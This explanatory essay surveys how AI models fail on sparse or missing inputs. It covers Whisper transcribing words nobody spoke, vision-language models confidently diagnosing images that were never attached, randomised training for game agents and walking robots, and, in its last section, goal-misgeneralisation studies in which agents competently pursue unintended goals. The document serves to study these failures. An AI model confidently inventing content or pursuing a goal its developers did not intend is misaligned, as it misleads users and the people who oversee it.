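OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022. Its transcripts are usually accurate, but they sometimes contain sentences that nobody spoke, which researchers call hallucinations. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by running 13,140 short recordings of 437 people through Whisper in April and May 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and the others formed a control group.

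The researchers compared two Whisper transcripts of each recording with a human transcript. They flagged recordings where the two differed and had more words than the human one, then reviewed these by hand. In one recording, the speaker had said a few words about bread and peanut butter. One transcript continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with an egg wash. The review confirmed invented text in 187 recordings and 1.4% of all transcripts. That is probably an undercount, since the method missed any invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

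Koenecke and colleagues judged that 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text contained something harmful. Violent or sexual content or demographic stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and false authority, such as thanking viewers or directing them to a website, in 8%. The study did not track whether the text harmed anyone. The errors do occur in practice. In interviews for an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper making up text.

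Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper invents text partly because pauses leave it with background noise to transcribe. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia, where 41% of the recording time had no speech, and in 1.2% of the other recordings, where 15% had none. The link is fairly weak, though. In their regression, increasing the non-speech share from 15% to 41% raises the odds of invented text by about 28%. Among speakers with aphasia, recordings with invented text averaged 42.4% non-speech, compared with 40.6% for those without it.

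Studies of recordings that contain no speech give much higher rates. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced words for 40.3% of 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), the same version produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. The rates depend heavily on the recordings, the settings and what counts as text. For example, Whisper large-v3 produced at least a punctuation mark for every clip in Zolkepli's test.

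When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds without speech to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds.

Zolkepli attributes the failure to Whisper's design. An encoder processes the audio, and a decoder writes text one piece at a time, like a language model. When the audio provides little information, the decoder produces text that was common in training. The invented phrases fit this explanation. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of those that Barański and colleagues collected, and others were credits for subtitlers, which suggests that the phrases came from video captions.

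Developers often train newer speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out those that look invented, and they usually cut the recordings down to the parts with speech. According to Zolkepli, these models therefore see almost no examples in which the right answer is an empty transcript. Silence is simpler than anything in their training data, but the data hardly covers it. Cutting out the silence can also hide failures in tests. Zolkepli's search for failures found them in 0.41% of clips from a collection cut to speech and 54.7% of clips from an uncut collection, although much of the material in both came from YouTube.

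*Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers on noise and found that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. In early 2024, Koenecke and colleagues had believed that the problem was specific to OpenAI, because five other companies' products invented nothing on the same 187 recordings. But those recordings had been chosen because Whisper had failed on them, which biased the comparison against Whisper.

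### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when Koenecke and colleagues repeated their test and only 12 of the 187 recordings still led to invented text. Users can also run a voice activity detector first, so that Whisper receives only the parts with speech. Barański and colleagues tried this on speech surrounded by other sounds. Without a detector, Whisper's word error rate was 105%, which can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. A good detector reduced the rate to 8.0%, and a weaker one only to 68.3%. Deleting repeated text and phrases on a list of common inventions, without a detector, reduced it to 17.1%. Combining this filter with the good detector reduced it to 6.5%.

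Training on recordings without speech also works, but it can make a model less likely to write anything, even when someone is speaking. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay using training data that included such recordings. It produced words for only 16.7% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper large-v3.

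Zolkepli added recordings in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model has to learn to tell whether "thanks for watching" is in the audio. In 33 matched comparisons, these recordings reduced invented words on real audio without voices in 31 and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. For the best model, the number of room-noise clips with invented words fell from 26 of 42 to one, and recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. It still produced words 47.8% of the time on real recordings without voices, though these came from a pool selected because another model had failed on them.

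Other researchers have changed the network's internal workings. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) targeted a few of the decoder's attention heads, the components that select which information to use at each step, and reduced invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80%. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that a simple linear rule applied to the encoder's activations can help predict when Whisper will invent text. Adjusting those activations during use lowered large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

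### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can make the same kind of error. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking about an image without attaching one. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions developers commonly use in tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

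Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the image. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image was missing.

A blank image can have a similar effect. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced photographs with entirely black images. The model still described people playing basketball or washing dishes, and its accuracy fell only slightly. *BTS* (2026) suggests one reason is that the language model inside such a system works on its own, so it can continue from the question alone when the image is missing.

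This also weakens the evidence that the models were using the images at all. On six standard tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when Asadi and colleagues removed the images. A small text-only model trained on the questions from a chest X-ray test beat radiologists on new questions by more than 10% on average. A model can do well in a rich environment without using the ability the test seems to measure, as the Pong agents did by relying on the opponent's paddle.

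When Asadi and colleagues told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped. They interpret this as the model answering more conservatively when told the image is missing. Asking a model how much it depends on the image is less useful. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) had ten models predict whether restoring a missing input would change their answers. The models underestimated the effect in 78 of 80 settings. The median rate of actual changes varied by task and reached 70.1%, while the median predicted rate never exceeded 9.6%.

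### Noticing an empty input and acting on it

The image alarms and the speech recognisers need different repairs. Image density is a valid measure of how probable an image is but a poor measure of how familiar it is, so a working alarm has to measure something else. Whisper's encoder already holds much of the information needed to recognise an almost empty input, but the decoder writes text anyway. Vision-language models may be similar. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found neurons that respond when the text mentions something absent from the image, and used them to correct some of the models' answers.

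A density alarm, which flags inputs that a model assigns low probability, might not help a speech recogniser handle silence. Silence compresses to almost nothing, so if audio models share image models' bias toward simple inputs, they would assign it a very high probability and the alarm would not go off. A voice activity detector works better because its designers knew exactly which kind of empty input to look for. For image models, checking that a file is attached is even easier.

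These checks help only if the system is allowed to return nothing. A recogniser can leave a transcript blank and a chatbot can ask for the image again, but a helicopter over featureless sand still needs an estimate of its motion.

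## Game agents and walking robots trained on randomised environments

A walking robot can't decline to act on unfamiliar ground, because it has to put its feet somewhere. Its developers therefore try to make training varied enough to cover the conditions it will meet in the real world. The best evidence that this works is a four-legged robot that learned to walk entirely in simulation and then crossed real mud, snow and undergrowth. In this section, a sparse environment has fewer obstacles or enemies or, for a walking robot, flatter ground.

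### How domain randomization works

Domain randomisation trains an agent in many randomly varied simulated environments so that the real one resembles one of them. The developer sets a range for each property that might differ between the simulator and the real world, such as friction or the height of steps. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a value from each range. The agent acts in the resulting environment, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's network to earn more reward. When the rewards stop improving, the developer freezes the network and uses it in the real environment.

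In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) measured how much training on randomised environments helps on six simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. They varied two or three physical properties per task, including mass, length and friction. The table gives the average percentage of successful episodes for three learning algorithms.

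| Algorithm | Trained and tested in one fixed environment | Trained and tested on varied environments | Tested outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |

Agents trained on varied environments did almost as well in new environments drawn from the same ranges as ordinary agents did in the single environment they trained in. In some cases they outperformed the ordinary agents in that fixed environment. This is an example of varied training carrying over to a plainer setting, though the fixed values lay inside every training range. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On the hopping robot, PPO succeeded 86% of the time in the fixed environment, 40% in varied ones and 10% outside the training conditions.

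Domain randomization maximises average reward, so an agent can fail in a rare environment and lose almost no reward. EPOpt is meant to correct this by training mostly on the 10% of episodes with the lowest rewards. It made PPO agents generalize better on three tasks and worse on the other three. Agents trained with EPOpt and A2C usually failed to learn even the fixed environment.

### The robot that learned to walk in simulation

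Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The controller used only measurements of the robot's joints and of its body's motion and orientation, without cameras. The simulated ground was always rigid and consisted of hills, slippery hills, fields of square steps 5 to 30 cm high, and staircases with steps of 2 to 20 cm. The researchers also randomised friction, pushed the robot at random and added noise to its sensor readings.

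That variety alone was not enough, so the researchers trained in two stages. A teacher network first learned by trial and error, with access to information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact shape of the ground and the forces on each foot. A student network then learned to copy the teacher using only the last two seconds of body measurements, through the DAgger method described earlier, with the teacher as the expert. When the researchers trained a student network directly, without a teacher, it never learned to balance.

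The training software also adjusted the terrain to the robot's current ability, favouring terrain on which the robot made good progress between 50% and 90% of the time over anything easier or harder. Teachers trained on uniformly random terrain had much lower success rates, because they often fell before they could learn anything.

The researchers then ran the student on real robots without further training. In a forest, they compared it with an earlier engineered controller. Energy use in the table is mechanical energy per unit of weight and distance, so lower is better.

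| Ground | Speed, learned (m/s) | Speed, engineered (m/s) | Energy use, learned | Energy use, engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.452 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.625 |
| Mud | 0.338 | 0.197 | 0.692 | 0.931 |
| Thick vegetation | 0.248 | failed | 1.23 | failed |

The figures overstate the engineered controller's performance because they cover only the stretches it managed to walk. It fell often, whereas the learned controller never fell. Two robots also used the learned controller in a DARPA competition for searching underground spaces, where it completed four 60-minute missions without failure. In a separate test, the robot carried a 10 kg load, about 23% of its own weight. The simulator had never included this load, but the robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the engineered controller could not climb any.

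The walking controller also relied on hand-built parts. A formula moved each foot up and down about 1.25 times a second, a rate taken from an earlier engineered controller, and the network adjusted the timing and the foot's position. Standard software estimated the body's motion, converted foot positions into joint angles and drove the joints, and a simple rule switched between standing and walking. The result is strong evidence that varied training works when combined with a good engineered starting point, but weaker evidence that it works alone.

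The controller could detect the ground only through its effects on the robot's body, so terrain that seems to lie outside the range of training could still produce familiar measurements. The simulator contained no mud, snow or plants, for example. Lee and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the robot's surroundings from the controller's internal activity. In thick vegetation, the reconstruction showed a force opposing the robot's motion, much like the random pushes in training. Measurements can also be familiar when the robot is in danger. The ground just before a cliff produces the same measurements as any other ground, and the robot would walk over the edge if told to.

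The robot did well on flat ground, which is the sparse case here. It walked at about 0.4 m/s in all eight directions tested, with an average heading error below 10 degrees, whether or not it carried the load. This was not guaranteed, because the terrain software moved away from terrain the robot had mastered. However, every staircase episode began on a flat section, and the software occasionally reused older terrain settings to prevent forgetting. Flat ground therefore stayed in training even though no terrain type was entirely flat.

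Later work has mostly focused on harder ground and more kinds of robot. *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) covers fast movement across footholds separated by gaps, *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) examines training across many robot bodies, and *T-GMP* (2026) concerns humanoids that adapt their movements to the terrain. The flat-ground measurements from 2020 are more direct evidence about transfer to simpler ground than success on a harder course.

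### Choosing environments by what the agent can still learn

Unsupervised environment design methods choose training environments based on the agent's current performance, which domain randomization ignores. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced one such method, PAIRED, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

PAIRED trains three networks together. One of them, the adversary, builds a maze by choosing where to put the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then try to reach the goal. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to use afterwards. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how much better it could have done:

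regret ≈ antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

If the goal is unreachable, both agents earn nothing and regret is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by building impossible mazes. An adversary that minimised the protagonist's reward would build them all the time. Regret is also zero in a maze that both agents solve equally well, so the adversary has to find something the protagonist can't yet do.

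The reward for reaching the goal falls with time, which favours the easiest such mazes. An agent that takes *M* steps out of an allowed *T* earns 1 − 0.9*M*/*T*. If the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails, a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps has a regret of 0.91, and one it solves in 200 steps has a regret of 0.28. The adversary therefore starts with short mazes and moves to longer ones as the protagonist improves.

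In principle, this solves the problem of the rare empty room. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five equally likely environments, in which a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in all five. Five other policies each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. Domain randomisation selects one of these unreliable policies because they average 80, against 75 for the reliable one. But each has a worst regret of 100, because the others score 100 in the environment where it scores 0. The reliable policy's worst regret is only 25, so minimising the worst regret selects it.

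They prove more generally that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart, then any policy that minimises worst-case regret also succeeds wherever possible. The result does not depend on how often an environment would occur at random. An agent that failed only in the empty room would have a large regret there, and the adversary could build that room any number of times. But the proof assumes that training has reached this optimum and that regret is measured exactly. In practice, the adversary has to discover the room and the antagonist has to solve it.

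### Mazes and empty grids

Dennis and colleagues tested each method on mazes that people had designed, with 10 trials for each of five training runs. Agents trained with PAIRED solved the Labyrinth level in 40% of trials and the Maze level in 18%. Agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither, and those trained against an adversary that minimised reward solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze.

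Longer training shrinks this advantage. According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents trained with plain domain randomization and up to 50 blocks also solve nearly all the test mazes after about 500 million training steps. Agents can therefore learn to navigate mazes by training among randomly placed blocks, at least in this small world, though it may take much longer.

Newer methods often still generate levels at random but choose which ones to repeat. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that Prioritized Level Replay draws random levels and returns to those with high estimated regret, and that ACCEL also makes small edits to those levels. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) found that, when training mazes were limited to 25 blocks, all the replay methods it tested scored significantly higher than PAIRED on unfamiliar mazes.

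Estimating regret remains the weak point. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) found that level-building networks trained on two common estimates did no better than domain randomization, and usually worse, but that a new estimate did better. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) varied the agent's task as well as the level. On one maze, domain randomization succeeded 6% of the time and level replay 62%, but on several others neither ever succeeded. *PACE* (2026) chooses environments based on changes in the agent's parameters, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret to agents that learn the wrong goal.

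PAIRED's tests also included an empty grid and a grid with 50 blocks, which changed only the number of blocks. Agents trained on random clutter did well on both, as did those trained with PAIRED. The researchers had expected these levels to be easy. They had also chosen their training settings partly by testing agents on a grid with only five blocks, so the result is not a fully independent test of sparse rooms.

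The agents probably succeeded partly because they saw only a 5 by 5 window of cells. In the simulator from the first section, which fills each cell with probability 0.2, a 10 by 10 room is almost never empty, but the 24 cells around an agent in its window are all clear in about one position in 210. If the agent walks forward and each step reveals five new cells, its view starts clear and stays clear for five steps about once in 56,000 tries. An agent with a limited view therefore gets plenty of practice with open floor, which an agent that sees the whole room almost never encounters.

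This explanation is limited because the agents also had a memory, so an agent that had walked 100 steps without seeing a block would be in an unfamiliar situation even if each view was familiar. A 13 by 13 grid is too small to test this properly, and a long flight over bare ground is a much harder case.

### Changing one element of a familiar game

Agents trained in a single unvarying game do much worse when something is removed from it. Witty and colleagues altered Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid, in five ways. Removing one to four of the five enemies and filling in one to four lines in advance both made the game simpler by the usual standards. The other three alterations added a line, moved one enemy along its path, or changed where the player started.

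Filling in lines beforehand and changing the starting position caused the two largest drops. With lines already filled, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without completing a single line. Filled lines reduce the available reward, but another agent trained on such boards earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, so the altered game was still quite playable and the original agent's failure came mainly from its training.

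The result for missing enemies is harder to interpret. An agent trained with enemies missing earned only 14% of the original agent's normal reward. That version was hard to learn even though it contained fewer threats, so a low score on it would not by itself show that unfamiliarity was to blame.

The original training had very little variety. The player and the enemies started in the same places every time, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable, so an agent could do well by learning one route. When Witty and colleagues started each training episode with 50 random actions, the agent's reward nearly doubled under all five alterations, even though those actions never removed an enemy or added a line. This is good evidence that one kind of variety can help with other kinds of change, but the agent was still far from reliable. Simply training for longer made generalization slightly worse.

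The researchers also measured the distance between each altered situation and the training situations, as represented in the network's last internal layer. The agent did worst where this distance was greatest. An alarm based on this distance might therefore have detected these failures, although the agent's own forecasts of its score did not.

The networks can learn simplified games. *HackAtari* (2024) reports that agents trained directly on altered Atari games learned to handle the changes. Giving agents a list of objects instead of raw pixels partly substitutes for such training. Blüml and colleagues found that one object-based system lost less than 30% of its performance on nine of their 15 altered games. Colour changes did not affect it, but many rule changes still caused large drops.

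Failures on new levels can be dangerous even when the levels come from the same generator. OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, trained agents on a limited number of levels containing lava. Some agents performed perfectly in training but walked into lava on new levels. In a simple grid world, averaging the outputs of several networks reduced these accidents, as did a separate classifier that blocked actions it predicted to be catastrophic. Averaging did not help much in CoinRun, a jumping game, because a jump can take about five steps to land and the agent can't change course in the air. Disagreement between the networks did help predict an accident one step ahead after training on ten levels. It helped less with a longer warning time or after training on 200 levels.

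### When training without noise works better

Despite these failures, matching training to the target as closely as possible is not always best. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found exceptions in 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basic strokes better indoors, even for a match in the wind.

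The researchers listed the probability of every possible change from one game state to the next and added small random numbers to these probabilities, so a ghost in Pac-Man could occasionally jump to a place it could not normally reach. One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the original. The researchers tested both groups in the noisy game and averaged the results over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes.

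In many variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher, and the gap remained at the end of training. The effect appeared with two learning algorithms, two ways of exploring and two levels of noise. It also appeared with a more meaningful change to the ghosts' behaviour. Agents trained against ordinary random ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones. On one of the Pac-Man boards, however, the agents trained in the noisy game finished ahead.

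To explain the difference, Bono and colleagues compared which combinations of state and action the two groups had tried. The groups' exploration differed more where the noisy-trained agents did better, and where it was much the same, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. The paper also reports correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the reward gap. These correlations have the opposite sign to what the paper's definition of the gap would imply, so the comparison between groups is safer to rely on.

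The main learners in this study stored a separate value for each combination of state and action, with no neural network to generalize between them. Noise makes these values slower to learn because the same action leads to different results. Clean training can therefore give better estimates from the same number of games if it visits the same combinations, but the agent has no useful values for any it misses. So matching the target environment's probabilities matters less than visiting the situations that arise there and learning the right response to each.

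The study tests transfer from a quiet game to a noisy one, the reverse of moving from a rich environment to a sparse one, so it can't show that noisy training is safe for a quiet target. It does show that added variety can hurt performance when training time is limited, which is a reason to keep some plain environments in the mixture. It is unclear whether the effect is common in real robots.

### What training has to vary

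Training covers a sparse environment only if it often reduces whatever is scarce there to a similarly low level. Randomising the positions of 40 obstacles produces many different rooms but never an empty one. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) uses mazes in which the number of blocks varies uniformly from 0 to 60, so about one level in 61 is empty. That is about 1.6 million empty levels in 100 million, compared with an expected 0.02 in 100 million from the simulator that fills each cell independently.

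Even this rate gives only a weak guarantee. By the formula for a slice of training, an agent with an overall error rate of 1% could fail on up to 61% of the empty levels. To lower that maximum to 5%, a fifth of the training levels would have to be empty. A developer can instead run a separate test on empty levels, which usually takes far fewer resources. Engineers who train a rover's path-ranking model on synthetic terrain face the same choice about how much flat ground to include.

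Training also needs to separate cues that usually occur together, like the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. Hiding the paddle in some games would leave the ball as the only reliable cue. Changing the paddle's colour would not be enough, because the agent could still rely on the paddle instead of the ball. For an agent with a memory, the length of empty stretches needs to vary too, since a few empty views in a row are poor preparation for a hundred.

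If each element is removed independently, games with every element removed are very rare, as empty rooms were. When a game has ten removable elements and each is missing from 10% of training games, all ten are missing from only one game in 10 billion. As with the rooms, the simulator can fix this by first drawing a removal rate for each game, uniformly from 0 to 1, and then removing each element at that rate. All ten are then missing from one game in 11. Methods that select levels by difficulty also need to bring such games back occasionally after the agent has mastered them, as the walking robot's training did with old terrain.

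## Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

Most of the game agents in the previous section failed by playing badly. An agent can also keep its skills in a sparser environment but use them to pursue a goal its developers did not want. In this section, a sparse environment has fewer threats or fewer things that earn reward.

### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a game on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent earns a point for each apple and nothing for picking up a shield. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point if it collides with one, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are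 none.

The researchers trained three groups of agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps respectively, then tested all of them for 200 steps. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. They still picked up some apples, so their behaviour was somewhere between the best strategy and a fixed preference for shields.

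At least one monster almost always remains during the first 25 steps. While monsters remain, an agent that always prefers shields makes the same moves and earns the same score as one that prefers them only when monsters are around. Training adjusts the network according to the score, so it had almost no basis for separating the two preferences. A grid without monsters may have been possible under the training distribution, but training did not cover it. The researchers changed only the length of the game. The agents then produced that grid themselves by destroying the monsters, and from that point the two preferences led to different moves.

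The scoring was correct throughout, and no agent earned points for a shield. Shields were valuable only because they saved points, and the short episodes ended before that value fell to zero.

The agents trained on 100 steps did encounter grids without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to the 200-step group. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

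In a second game from the same paper, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. The chance that a new tree appears falls from 0.3 when the grid is nearly full to about 0.09 when one tree is left, and to one in a million when there are none. While the agent was unskilled, it rarely reduced the number of trees by much, so chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly every grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time. This agent never stopped learning, and it eventually learned to leave the last few trees standing. In a version where an empty grid stays empty, it never recovered.

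### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The researchers trained agents on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, usually using 100,000 levels per agent. The layouts therefore varied widely, but the researchers kept one feature of each game constant in training and changed it in the test.

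In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the hazards as competently as before.

The agent's success rate doesn't fully reveal that it is pursuing the wrong goal, because the coin is often on its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved, and it reached the coin in 59.1% of them. A simple program that chose between three rightward moves reached it in 55.5%. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible.

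When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it in the test. Doing so in more levels raised the likelihood further.

They also used two mazes. In one, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese spread over a region around the corner. Results improved as the region grew, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In the other maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

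Keys and Chests is the closest of these games to the one with monsters. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

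In each game the wrong goal was probably easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that depend on simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress, as collecting keys does when each chest requires one. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, makes a similar argument about the monsters. The goal "collect shields and apples" doesn't require checking whether any monsters remain, so more settings of the network's parameters should produce it, and training is more likely to reach one of them. The post reports no experiment, and a commenter suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are.

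Some evidence now supports the commenter's view. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one kind of object in a maze and then, in many cases, a second kind. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what the agent finally preferred.

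### Two definitions

Both papers from 2022 define goal misgeneralization by how an agent behaves, and neither requires it to have a goal written anywhere inside it. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the test environment. Under one explanation the agent is pursuing some reward *R*, and under the other it is a "device" *d* that follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it:

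*p*(τ, agent) = sum over all *R* of *p*(τ given *R*) × prior probability of *R*

*p*(τ, device) = sum over all *d* of *p*(τ given *d*) × prior probability of *d*

Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first quantity is, on average, larger than the second. The researchers tried this on scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led straight to the target's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so nobody can apply it directly to a game like CoinRun.

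The definition from Shah and colleagues covers any learning system, including those that never receive rewards. It requires three things in the test environment: the system is capable of the intended task, its behaviour does not fit that task, and its behaviour does fit a different task. "Capable" means that a small amount of further training or prompting would make the system do the task well.

The main practical difference between the definitions is the capability condition. Suppose a CoinRun agent runs expertly to the right because its network cannot detect coins, and teaching it to detect them would take as long as training a new agent. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a newer formal definition that also requires the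 agent to remain capable in the new situations. It proves that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which still uses the coin as its example, distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where developers give a system a goal that poorly represents what they want. The agent's reward usually shows which has happened. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward earns a lot of it while doing something unwanted, whereas the agent that ran past the coin earned little.

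### Why competence can make things worse

An incompetent agent mostly causes accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong goal can bring about bad outcomes that would hardly ever happen by accident. Langosco and colleagues see this as the main reason to treat the two failures separately.

Shah and colleagues measured the difference between losing skills and using them for the wrong goal. They tested an agent from earlier research that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, so following the partner worked well. They then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it through the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its own past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside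 down, it also failed, but it got stuck in one place and lost very little reward.

A wrong goal isn't always worse than incompetence, though. The agents that went on collecting shields lost some apples, whereas an agent that had stopped moving would have collected none. The harm depends on how far the goal departs from the intended one and on what the environment allows the agent to do. But purposeful behaviour is harder to recognise as a failure. An operator who sees a robot standing still in an empty room knows that something is wrong, but might not realise that one crossing the room is heading for the wrong door.

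### Did the training ever specify the goal?

Critics can object that these agents did nothing wrong. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" describe the task equally well, and only the researchers know which one they meant.

This is largely right about the simplest versions of the experiments. An agent trained only on yellow lines had no evidence about whether people wanted yellow things or lines. Langosco and colleagues accept that training in CoinRun and the mazes left the goal underspecified, so the outcome depended on what the learning method happened to favour.

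But the same failure occurs when the training does specify the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the 2025 study from the previous section, includes a maze game in which the cheese is in one corner except in a known share of the training levels. Going to the corner earned nothing in most of those exceptions, so a perfect learner would have dropped the habit. With ordinary training on random levels, agents still headed for the corner until the share reached about 10%.

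Their first theorem explains how this can happen. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong one loses at most α from its average score. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that still pursues the wrong goal. If the cheese has been moved in 1% of the levels, ignoring it lowers the average score by at most 0.01, which is easy to overlook beside the ordinary errors of a half-trained agent. This is the coverage problem from the first section, applied to goals.

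Developers also can't specify everything in advance. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training period. They give the example of an assistant that learns, before a pandemic, to book restaurant tables for someone's meetings. Because nobody thinks to include a pandemic in the data, the assistant may keep pressing for restaurants when its user wants a video call.

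### Are these goals or just misleading features?

Another objection is that the word "goal" adds nothing. Image classifiers have long relied on spurious features, such as snow behind wolves in photographs, and an agent that runs to a wall might also be relying on a spurious feature, only in a sequence of images.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green, which a preference for colour over shape would not explain. Agents receive the picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. The likely explanation is that each agent had learned to find its target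 mainly through one arbitrary channel. Agents whose training differed only in its random seed could end up with opposite preferences.

They also found that shrinking the picture for the agent in the original test made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The 89% figure for the gem may therefore partly reflect what the agent could see.

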